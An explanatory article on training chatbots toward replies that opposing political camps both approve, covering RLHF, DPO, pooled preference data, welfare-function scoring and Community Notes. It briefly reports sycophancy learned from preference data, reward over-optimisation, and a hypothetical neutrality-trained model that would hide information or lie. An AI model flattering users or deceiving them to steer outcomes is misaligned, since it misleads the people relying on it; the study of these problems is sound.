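# Training chatbots to give replies that opposing groups accept

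## What does it mean to train a chatbot towards broadly acceptable replies?

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgements. People read a model's replies and pick the ones they think are better, and training then makes the model more likely to give replies like those. For most requests, such as a recipe or a fix for faulty code, these raters want roughly the same thing. But they want different things from replies about abortion, immigration or policing, and a reply that satisfies one camp can look like propaganda to another. Since 2022, researchers have tried to use such judgements differently, by training models to favour replies that people who disagree with each other all find respectful, fair and useful.

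### One question, three replies

Suppose a user asks whether their city should move part of its police budget to social services. The chatbot could answer yes, arguing that officers spend many hours on calls about mental illness and homelessness, which they have little training to handle, and that nurses and caseworkers would do more with the money. It could instead give that argument one paragraph and the opposing argument another, saying that slower police response hurts people in high-crime neighbourhoods first and that a city can hire caseworkers without losing officers. Or it could decline, explain that it does not take positions on politics, and suggest the local news.

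Readers can agree or disagree with the one-sided reply because it has a conclusion. The two-sided reply has none, but a supporter and an opponent of the budget shift might both approve of it, meaning that they consider it a good answer to the question. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and approval separately by asking 7,434 Americans where they stood on contested issues, including police funding, and then what they thought of a chatbot's reply. People who disagreed strongly about an issue often approved of the same reply.

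Some participants disliked two-sided replies. One objected to such a reply on school vouchers, writing, "There are not two sides of this coin". On police funding, the liberal side's approval was 14% lower for a two-sided reply than for one that argued their case. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to readers who object to seeing the other side's argument at all.

Respect is also a separate matter. A supporter of the budget shift might approve of a one-sided reply whether it treats opponents as reasonable people or as callous ones. The refusal is polite but helps nobody. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal can be free of slant and still get much less approval than a better reply would. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, goes further and treats a refusal to engage with some arguments as a failure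 to respect the user's independence.

None of the questions in the 2026 study used the word "respectful", but the closest one asked whether the reply was fair. Two-sided replies scored somewhat less than 10% lower on approval than replies that took the participant's own side, but at most 2% lower on fairness. People can apparently consider a reply fair while wishing it had taken their side. This gap should not be overstated, because answers to all the questions rose and fell together so closely that Stray and colleagues treated them as measures of one underlying attitude.

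Agreement, approval and respect all concern the reply, while hostility concerns other people. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes ideological polarisation, which is difference over policy, from affective polarisation, which is emotional dislike of people on the other political side. An opponent of the budget shift could read the two-sided reply, rate it highly, and think no better of the people who want to cut police funding. Another reader might resent a reply that makes the other side look decent, but soften towards that side anyway. Ratings of replies cannot detect either outcome. To detect them, a researcher has to measure feelings about the other side, and compare people who read the reply with people who did not, or with the same people beforehand.

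### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text written by people. This makes it fluent, but its answers may not be good, and it also learns to imitate human errors and prejudices. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to score well on a model of human judgement while staying close to its starting behaviour. OpenAI described the procedure in an early project on summarising Reddit posts, and the same steps apply to conversation.

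Developers collect a set of prompts, and a model writes two or more candidate replies to each. A rater then says which is better. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that comparison is useful because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater often answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with five points if the developer allows ties and an even number if not. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a choice of A or B before training on it. Ideally, the candidates come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because writing style varies between models.

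These judgements are the preference data. They only compare the replies shown, so a rater may choose a poor reply because the other is worse. For example, a rater who sees the one-sided reply on police funding next to the refusal cannot ask for the two-sided one.

The developer next trains a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a number, the reward, as a prediction of how good people will judge the reply to be. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

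P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities.

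Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. If the model currently gives the one-sided police reply a reward of 1.4 and the two-sided reply 0.4, it predicts a 27% chance that a rater will pick the two-sided reply. When a rater does pick it, training raises that reply's reward and lowers the other reply's. Over many thousands of comparisons, the rewards settle at the values that best predict raters' choices.

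In the last stage the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards whatever scored well. For a prompt x and a reply y, the quantity it tries to raise is

r(x, y) − β · log( p_now(y | x) / p_start(y | x) )

The two p terms are the probabilities that the chatbot gives this reply now and at the start of the stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for the change. The average of the log term over replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

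Without that penalty, the chatbot would drift towards text that the reward model rates highly but people don't. OpenAI tested this by training summarisers under penalties of different strengths and asking people to judge the summaries. Beyond a certain point, optimising harder for the reward made the summaries worse. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a risk with any reward, including one used as a proxy for agreement between political camps.

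Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces each reply's reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the change in the log-probability the chatbot gives that reply, so training raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's.

Under either method, a chatbot picks up its raters' tastes, including some that nobody meant to teach. Most raters in the summarising project tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing to the maximum permitted length. Where people disagree about what a good reply is, OpenAI warned, the method offers no way to decide between them, because it optimises for a behaviour only once somebody has defined it. OpenAI advised hiring raters from the groups that the technology will affect, but a varied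 set of raters does not by itself produce replies that the various groups accept. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for who made each choice, and in pooled training, the simplest arrangement, developers train one reward model on everyone's judgements without recording who made them.

### Bridging, majority rule and flattery

The alternative, bridging, favours replies that are acceptable to people who otherwise disagree, rather than those that the most people approve of. These two aims can conflict. Suppose 70 of 100 raters want to move the police money and 30 do not.

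| Reply | Supporters who approve (of 70) | Opponents who approve (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, in favour | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Two-sided | 45 | 20 | 65 |

A developer who wants bridging trains the chatbot towards the two-sided reply, which about two thirds of each camp approve, even though a developer who wanted the most approvals in total would choose the one-sided reply. Some supporters will like the two-sided reply less, and the formula determines how much less is tolerable and how equal the camps' approval has to be. Stray and colleagues propose aiming for maximum equal approval, which means considering only the replies where neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling, and choosing the one with the most equal approval between sides.

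Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, can win a lot of approval without bridging. A sycophantic chatbot that infers a user's leanings from the wording of the question will endorse the budget shift to a supporter and condemn it to an opponent, and both will be satisfied. Bridging requires that the same reply satisfy them both. Chatbots can learn sycophancy from preference data, because people tend to reward agreement with themselves. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. For bridging, other people must judge them too, including people who would never have phrased the question that way.

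Bridging also leaves room for chatbots to change people's opinions, since good arguments should be able to persuade. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) considers training a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote. A developer could do this by measuring the shift in voting intention after each conversation and penalising it. But the resulting model would keep people from changing their minds, by hiding information or lying if that worked. Ovadya and Thorburn likewise want mutual understanding and trust across a divide, and say explicitly that they do not mean making everyone believe the same things.

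### Where the idea came from

Before "bridging" was applied to algorithms, researchers on social capital had long used the word for ties between people who differ, and "bonding" for ties within a group. Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, applied "bridging" to social media in a working paper, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy?* The idea drew criticism almost at once. Clyde (2022) responded to the paper that February in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*.

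*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), published in full in May, argued that platforms reward divisiveness because they mostly rank posts by expected engagement. Sensational and hostile posts hold attention, so the ranking promotes them, and politicians and journalists who need attention learn to produce more of them. Ovadya proposed that platforms instead reward posts that lead to positive interactions across diverse audiences, and pointed to Birdwatch, Twitter's system for user-written notes on misleading posts, as a limited working experiment. Later that year, a team at DeepMind became the first to train a language model to write statements that a group of people with differing opinions could endorse.

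Many people see the same social-media post, so a platform that ranks posts can observe how different audiences react to each one. A chatbot's reply is usually read only by the person who asked, and developers cannot tell from that person's thumbs-up whether the reply was bridging or flattering. They therefore have to show the same reply to people on each side and collect their ratings. Much existing data does not allow this comparison. Stray and colleagues, for example, could not use PRISM, a large collection of ratings from many countries, because each participant wrote their own prompts and the data did not include their positions on the issues.

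### Why developers care now

Political questions are a small but not negligible part of what people ask chatbots. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About half of adults use chatbots, and 8% of all adults said they were using them for information about the elections. The figure was 11% among adults under 50, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the same survey. Most people who used chatbots for election information wanted candidates' positions or a check on something they had heard, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for.

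In Britain, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen's *How AI is shaping elections* found in 2026 that 20.3% of 2,137 adults used chatbots to find political information, compared with 9% in a different sample two years earlier. About 93% of the respondents had used a chatbot, so the sample may lean towards keen users. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which draws on usage records, puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. The share rose by about a fifth in states that held primaries in May.

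Chatbots may influence people even without giving advice. Stray describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which talking about politics with several different models shifted voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had instructed the models to persuade. Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and developers responded by tuning their models against their own neutrality tests. Stray and colleagues object that these tests measure only liberal or conservative slant in the American sense, and don't measure what people on either side think of the replies.

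## Why does pooling everyone's ratings favour the largest group?

Pooled training gives each reply a single reward, even when raters disagree about it. Even if that reward reflects the disagreement accurately, the trained chatbot can end up almost never writing the reply the smaller group prefers.

### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices best when it predicts a 60% chance that a rater picks A, which requires a reward gap of

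r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The minority has lost nothing yet, because the gap encodes the split exactly. The imbalance comes from the next stage, when developers train the chatbot on these rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the chatbot with the best score, after the penalty for change, writes reply y with probability

p_trained(y) ∝ p_start(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

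where β is again the strength of that penalty. If A and B were equally likely at the start, the trained chatbot writes them in the ratio e^(0.405/β). Rafailov and colleagues use a β of 0.1 by default, which multiplies the reward gap by ten, and e^4.05 is about 58. The chatbot therefore writes A about 58 times as often as B.

| Penalty strength β | A's share of replies if 60% of raters prefer it | A's share if 51% prefer it |
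|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. With no penalty, it always writes the majority's reply, however slim the majority. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "preference collapse" when the minority's preference all but disappears, and point out that this can happen even with a perfect reward model.

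Strength 1 works only if the chatbot starts out writing A and B equally often. If it started out writing B nine times as often as A, then at strength 1 it would end up writing A only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer A. Uneven starts seem to be normal. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and found that the starting model was often much more likely to write one than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of its word probabilities and so is usually much lower for a longer reply. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a term that favours variety, and it reduced the mismatch between chatbot and reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on a smaller model.

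When 60% of users prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, a chatbot can match that split by writing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking. It then gives 48% of users the reply they like less, compared with 40% if it always writes A. Neither approach helps to find a third reply that both groups would accept.

### More than two replies

With more than two candidate replies, the largest group does not always win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's politics. It proves that when there is hidden context, pooled training ranks replies by their Borda count, the average rate at which a reply wins its comparisons with the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate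 one point for every rival a voter ranks below it.

At the best fit, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that each reply will win as many comparisons as it actually won. If every pair of replies is compared equally often, a reply with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

Suppose raters rank four replies to the question about moving police money to social services. The 60% who support the move put the reply in favour first, then the two-sided reply, the refusal, and the reply against. The other 40% put the reply against first, then the two-sided reply, the refusal, and the reply in favour.

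| Reply | Average win rate without the refusal | Average win rate with the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 60% | 60% |
| Two-sided | 50% | 67% |
| Against | 40% | 40% |
| Refusal | – | 33% |

Without the refusal, the majority's favourite has the highest reward. Adding the refusal gives the two-sided reply the highest reward, because everybody prefers it to a refusal. No rater has changed their mind, and 60% still prefer the reply in favour to the two-sided one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes a smaller example in which five people rank colours. Three of them like blue best, but red wins by seven points to six because those three all rank red second.

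So pooled training can produce a bridging reply, but only by luck. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can favour broadly acceptable second choices over what a majority strongly wants, and that adding near-copies of a reply can change the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise finds that the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the raters compared. A developer who collected fewer refusals could get a more partisan chatbot from the same raters.

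The Borda result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random. It also needs a reward model that can give any reply any score, a condition that *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and others that uses different assumptions. In that result, RLHF follows the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison, so the reply in favour would win with or without the refusal.

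### A minority with strong views

A comparison records which reply somebody prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority have slightly less to read, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

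Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points per student on average, but a reply that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. Similarly, a reply about policing could win most comparisons because most readers find it slightly livelier, even though a few find it deeply insulting.

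Raters choose more reliably when their preferences are stronger, but only up to a point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, doubling the difference in value between two replies from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing the better one only from 95% to 99.8%. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows, for a simplified reward model, that fitting to pooled ratings gives more weight to people who are unsure and less to people who are confident. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

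Giving strong views more weight carries an acknowledged risk that a chatbot could end up catering to whoever is most extreme. Developers also can't assume that raters will report their preferences honestly. In the police example, supporters of the budget shift could falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the two-sided reply. The two-sided reply's win rate would then fall to 47%, and the supporters' favourite reply would win.

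### How much benefit can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) put a limit on how much users can lose. They assume that each user gets some benefit, between 0 and 1, from each reply. Distortion is the average benefit of the best possible chatbot divided by the average benefit of the trained chatbot, for whichever population of users makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means that users lose nothing, and a distortion of 2 means that they could get as little as half the achievable benefit.

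Each user in this analysis chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, where a number s determines how reliably they pick the reply that benefits them more. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) If a user picks the worst possible reply over the best possible one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

Suppose users choose with that reliability, and 10.5% of them get a benefit of 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining users get nothing from the special reply and 0.05 from each of the others. When the special reply is compared with another, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 44% of the time, so every pair of replies splits 50-50 in the pooled data. No amount of such data would reveal which reply is the special one, even though its average benefit is 0.105, more than twice the 0.045 of the others.

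Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that, if each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 4.6 this is about 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves it. Developers who use this method estimate how often people prefer each reply to every other reply, rather than fitting a single reward to each one. They treat training as a game between two players who both choose replies and try to have theirs preferred. The chatbot learns an equilibrium strategy, a mix of replies that no other permitted mix beats on average.

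RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting behaviour, their distortion is above D and at most D², which is about 5.5 for s = 4.6. With a limit, distortion can grow exponentially as s increases, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper bound.

The exponential case needs a rather unlucky set-up. Almost all comparisons involve a popular reply that the starting chatbot hardly ever writes, so the limit keeps it from switching to that reply. It must choose between two others, whose rewards depend mostly on how each did against the popular one. A tiny group that loves one of the two can give it the higher reward, even if the other would benefit people far more on average. Such a mismatch between the replies compared and those the chatbot writes is less likely when the candidate replies come from the model in training, as they ideally do. Gölz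 and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons match what the starting chatbot writes.

These bounds all assume a single prompt, unlimited data, and benefits that can be added up across people. They are also worst cases, so they don't predict how much a typical chatbot loses. A method that does well on average benefit can still be partisan. In the police example, 60% of raters prefer the reply in favour to each of the others, so Nash learning without a limit on change would always choose it. The Borda count chose the two-sided reply once the refusal was included. Gölz and colleagues call high average benefit necessary but not sufficient for a diverse population.

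Serving each group separately can reduce the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that uses what a chatbot provider knows about its users to give different groups different replies. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This is sensible for recommending coffee, but on political questions it would mean giving each camp the replies it prefers.

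### One rater per pair

Much of the disagreement between raters goes unrecorded, although the theory assumes that the data contain it. OpenAI's summarising project usually collected one judgement per comparison so that it could get through more comparisons, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) still describes one rater per comparison as the convention.

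If raters would split 60/40 between two replies, a single judgement records only which reply one rater preferred. The reward model can still learn from thousands of similar pairs that raters are divided, but nobody can tell from one pair whether everyone would agree with the rater or only a small minority would. Also, the largest group among raters may not be the largest group among users. Five contractors supplied about half of the training data for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web.

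Developers who collect several judgements often take the majority or the average. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) notes that this can erase minority perspectives. Some developers then publish only the combined scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares groups of raters, could not use the HelpSteer2 dataset because it contains combined scores and does not record who gave the individual ratings.

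Standard reward modelling treats disagreement as noise, and some of it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Two different raters agreed about as often in OpenAI's projects, although the tasks were different and ten people is a very small sample. But *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements by cause and traced most of them to things like unclear requests and differences in style. People who read a vague question differently or like shorter answers are not making mistakes, but they are not necessarily in opposing political camps.

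Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether more judgements per pair of replies would help. They first compared an existing reward model's predictions with three people's estimates of how ten users would divide between two replies. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer but only 0.57 for questions with several valid answers. They then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained a new reward model to score the two replies further apart when the ten judgements agreed. The correlation rose to 0.63 for questions with several valid answers and barely changed for those with one. The test had only 150 pairs, and the extra judgements came from an AI, whose answers may not vary as different people's would.

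Even real judgements from many people would solve only part of the problem. They would help the reward model learn that raters split 60/40, but a reward model that has learned this split correctly still leads to the 58-to-1 ratio. To protect the smaller camp, developers also need to know which camp each rater belongs to and use a rule that takes this into account.

### Where pooling is harmless

For many requests, no group loses by pooling. If everyone prefers the working code to the broken code, for example, the working code has the highest Borda count. Brodkey and colleagues prove a version of this for their method: a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite reply and the chatbot is free to give it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even when people disagree, pooled training ranks replies by average benefit if people's deviations from the average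 are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. That condition may roughly hold for small differences in taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where one reply matters enormously to one group.

Disagreements between groups can also cancel out. *Whose Gold?* compared crowdworkers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of replies from six models. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the models in the same order, so pooling their ratings would not have changed which model looked best. In a ranking of ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement would change the order with a probability of 0.86.

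Bridging depends on how the camps differ from each other. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 60% of liberals prefer answers with bullet points. Pooling overrides the other 40% but favours neither political side. If the data don't record who made each choice, this split looks the same as one in which the 60% are all liberals and the 40% all conservatives.

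## How can approval across opposed groups be scored?

If developers record each rater's camp, they can score every reply separately for each camp by averaging that camp's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They then need a rule for combining these scores, because the replies one camp likes more are often the ones the other likes less. Most rules come from welfare economics and from websites where large groups discuss policy, and they do not all select the same reply.

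Suppose 60% of raters support moving police money to social services and 40% oppose it. Reply A argues for the move. Reply B presents both sides' arguments well, and reply C presents them less well.

| Reply | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

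### Average, minimum and product

If the first group makes up a share w of the raters, and the groups' scores are s₁ and s₂, the average is

w · s₁ + (1 − w) · s₂

A wins under this rule, by 0.62 to 0.60. Averaging everyone's ratings without looking at camps would give the same numbers.

The minimum, min(s₁, s₂), is the score of the less satisfied group. B scores higher on this measure because opponents give A only 0.2. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) reports that Remesh, an online discussion platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores statements this way. A drawback is that the more satisfied group's score has no effect. A reply with scores of 0.95 and 0.6 would only tie with B, although it is much better for one group and no worse for the other.

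The product, s₁ × s₂, is also highest for B, and it rises with approval in either camp. Polis, a platform that informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing, uses it under the name "group-aware consensus". Participants submit comments on a policy question and vote on each other's, and Polis ranks the comments by the product of the groups' approval rates. A gain in one camp can offset some loss in the other. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.36, the same as B, so one camp's approval can fall by a third if the other's rises by half. But if one camp's approval is zero, the product is zero, however high the other's is.

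Polis and Remesh collect votes for or against, so they apply the same arithmetic to the share of each group that approves instead of its average rating. Polis also adjusts for small numbers of votes by calculating each group's rate as (approvals + 1) / (votes + 2). Two approvals from two votes therefore count as 75%, and a group that has not voted on a comment counts as 50%.

### From average to minimum

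Developers do not have to choose between these extremes. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a family of social welfare functions, which are formulas that combine several people's or groups' scores into one number. For two groups, the formula is

W = ( w · s₁^(1−α) + (1 − w) · s₂^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here α is the degree of inequality aversion, which can be 0 or more. When α is 0, the formula gives the average. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches s₁^w · s₂^(1−w), a version of the product in which larger groups count for more. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches the minimum.

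Reply A's score falls from 0.62 at α = 0 to 0.56 at 0.5, 0.49 at 1 and 0.38 at 2. B's score stays at 0.60 because both groups are equally satisfied with it. B scores higher than A once α exceeds about 0.17, so a developer who cares even slightly about inequality would choose B.

Bakker and colleagues, who built the DeepMind system that wrote statements for people with differing opinions, applied the formula to individuals rather than camps. Their groups were small enough that they could use a prediction of how much each member would agree with a statement. Scoring individuals removes the need to define camps. It also lowers a statement's score when members of the same camp disagree about it, which the two-group version does not do.

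These formulas assume that a score of 0.6 means the same thing whoever gives it. Bakker and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it may not hold. If opponents of the budget shift distrust AI and rate every reply 20% lower than they otherwise would, the minimum will more often be their score, and the minimum rule will favour them. The product is safer here because lowering all of one camp's scores by 20% lowers every product by 20% and leaves the ranking unchanged.

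Changing the formula may make little difference in practice. Bakker and colleagues tested statements chosen under different welfare functions and found no reliable differences in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member, possibly because each choice was made from the same model's 16 candidate statements. If nearly everyone prefers one candidate to the rest, it will be chosen under every function.

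### Maximum equal approval

With maximum equal approval, Stray and colleagues aim for equality directly, but only among replies that no other reply improves on at no cost to either side. Formally, a reply y qualifies only if there is no other reply y′ such that

s₁(y′) ≥ s₁(y) and s₂(y′) ≥ s₂(y), with at least one of the two strictly greater

The qualifying replies make up the Pareto frontier. The winner is the reply on that frontier with the smallest imbalance, |s₁ − s₂|.

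In the example, A and B are on the frontier. C is not, because both camps prefer B. The imbalance is 0.7 for A and 0 for B, so B is chosen. C's imbalance is also 0, so only the frontier condition rules it out. If a developer trained a chatbot for balance alone, B would score no better than C, or than gibberish that both camps rate at 0. The chatbot would even be rewarded for displeasing whichever camp was more satisfied.

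Other measures of imbalance, such as the ratio of the two scores, are also reasonable. Another option is to choose the frontier reply whose lower score is highest. In theory, all these methods select the same reply. Small changes of wording can shift approval slightly, so Stray and colleagues expect the frontier to be roughly continuous. If some replies on it please one side more and some please the other more, the frontier must cross the line where the scores are equal. It can cross only once, because one side's approval always falls along the frontier as the other's rises.

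But developers can test only a limited number of replies, so the measures can disagree. Suppose the only two candidates have scores of (0.75, 0.60) and (0.52, 0.62). Both are on the frontier, since each is better for one side. The second has the smaller gap, 0.10 against 0.15, so it has maximum equal approval under the usual measure. The first has the higher minimum and seems the better choice, because switching to the second would lower one side's approval by 0.23 and raise the other's by only 0.02. This was rarely a problem in the large human study by Stray and colleagues, where the measures gave similar results.

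Maximum equal approval is also hard to use as a training reward. Whether a reply is on the frontier depends on what other replies exist, so a reward model cannot determine this from one reply alone. It can, however, score each reply separately by its minimum approval across the groups. If the frontier is continuous, as they expect, the reply with the highest possible minimum also has maximum equal approval, so a developer could aim for that reply by training on the minimum.

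### Community Notes scores without groups

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, on Twitter (now X). Users write notes on misleading posts and rate whether each other's notes are helpful. According to *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, a note originally needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large enough political majority could reach that figure on its own.

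The replacement, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, is the best-known bridging algorithm. It does not sort raters into groups. Instead it tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the global mean, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters and lower for harsh ones.
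- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note intercept, the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint do not explain. It is the note's score.

The algorithm chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors and a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint factor, so the algorithm accounts for as much as it can with the viewpoint factors and uses the intercepts for the rest.

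Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and the algorithm has used earlier ratings to assign left-leaning raters a viewpoint factor of −1 and right-leaning raters a factor of +1. (The signs are arbitrary, and the algorithm has information only about who tends to agree with whom, not about anyone's politics.) Three notes receive ten ratings each.

| Ratings | Share helpful | Note's viewpoint factor | Note intercept |
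|---|---|---|---|
| 9 left-leaning raters say helpful, 1 right-leaning rater says unhelpful | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 left-leaning and 5 right-leaning raters all say helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 left-leaning raters all say helpful | 100% | −0.42 | 0.08 |

For the first note, a viewpoint factor of −0.5 accounts for all the ratings. The prediction is 0.5 + (−1)(−0.5) = 1 for left-leaning raters and 0.5 + (1)(−0.5) = 0 for the right-leaning one. The intercept can therefore stay at 0, even if more left-leaning raters approve of the note.

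Viewpoint cannot explain the second note's ratings, because any factor that raised the prediction for one side would lower it for the other. The intercept therefore has to rise. The third note is ambiguous, since either a high intercept or a left-leaning viewpoint would fit ten approvals from the left. The penalties decide the matter. The intercept's penalty is five times as heavy, so the cheapest solution puts five times as much of the missing 0.5 on the viewpoint factor. (The penalties also shrink the other values slightly, which the table leaves out.)

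A note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to count as helpful. Only the second note reaches it, although all three would have passed the old 84% rule.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by surveying Twitter users who were not in Birdwatch. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. Notes that had passed the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. Readers also seemed to find the new algorithm's notes more helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But the team had used this survey to choose between algorithms, which may make the chosen one look better than it is. A second survey, which also included notes with somewhat lower scores, found a 26% reduction in agreement.

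A high note intercept does not guarantee equal approval, either. In the second survey, nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. The algorithm balances viewpoints among its own raters, who may be divided differently from the wider public.

Another weakness, which Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, is that careless raters count as much as careful ones. Once the algorithm has estimated everything else, a note's score is roughly the unweighted average of its ratings after subtracting the global mean, leniency and viewpoint. New raters also start with a viewpoint factor near 0, so the algorithm treats partisan newcomers as neutral until they have rated more notes. The paper's proposed fix gives more weight to raters whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, better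 match the estimated quality of notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the modified algorithm needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy on high-traffic notes.

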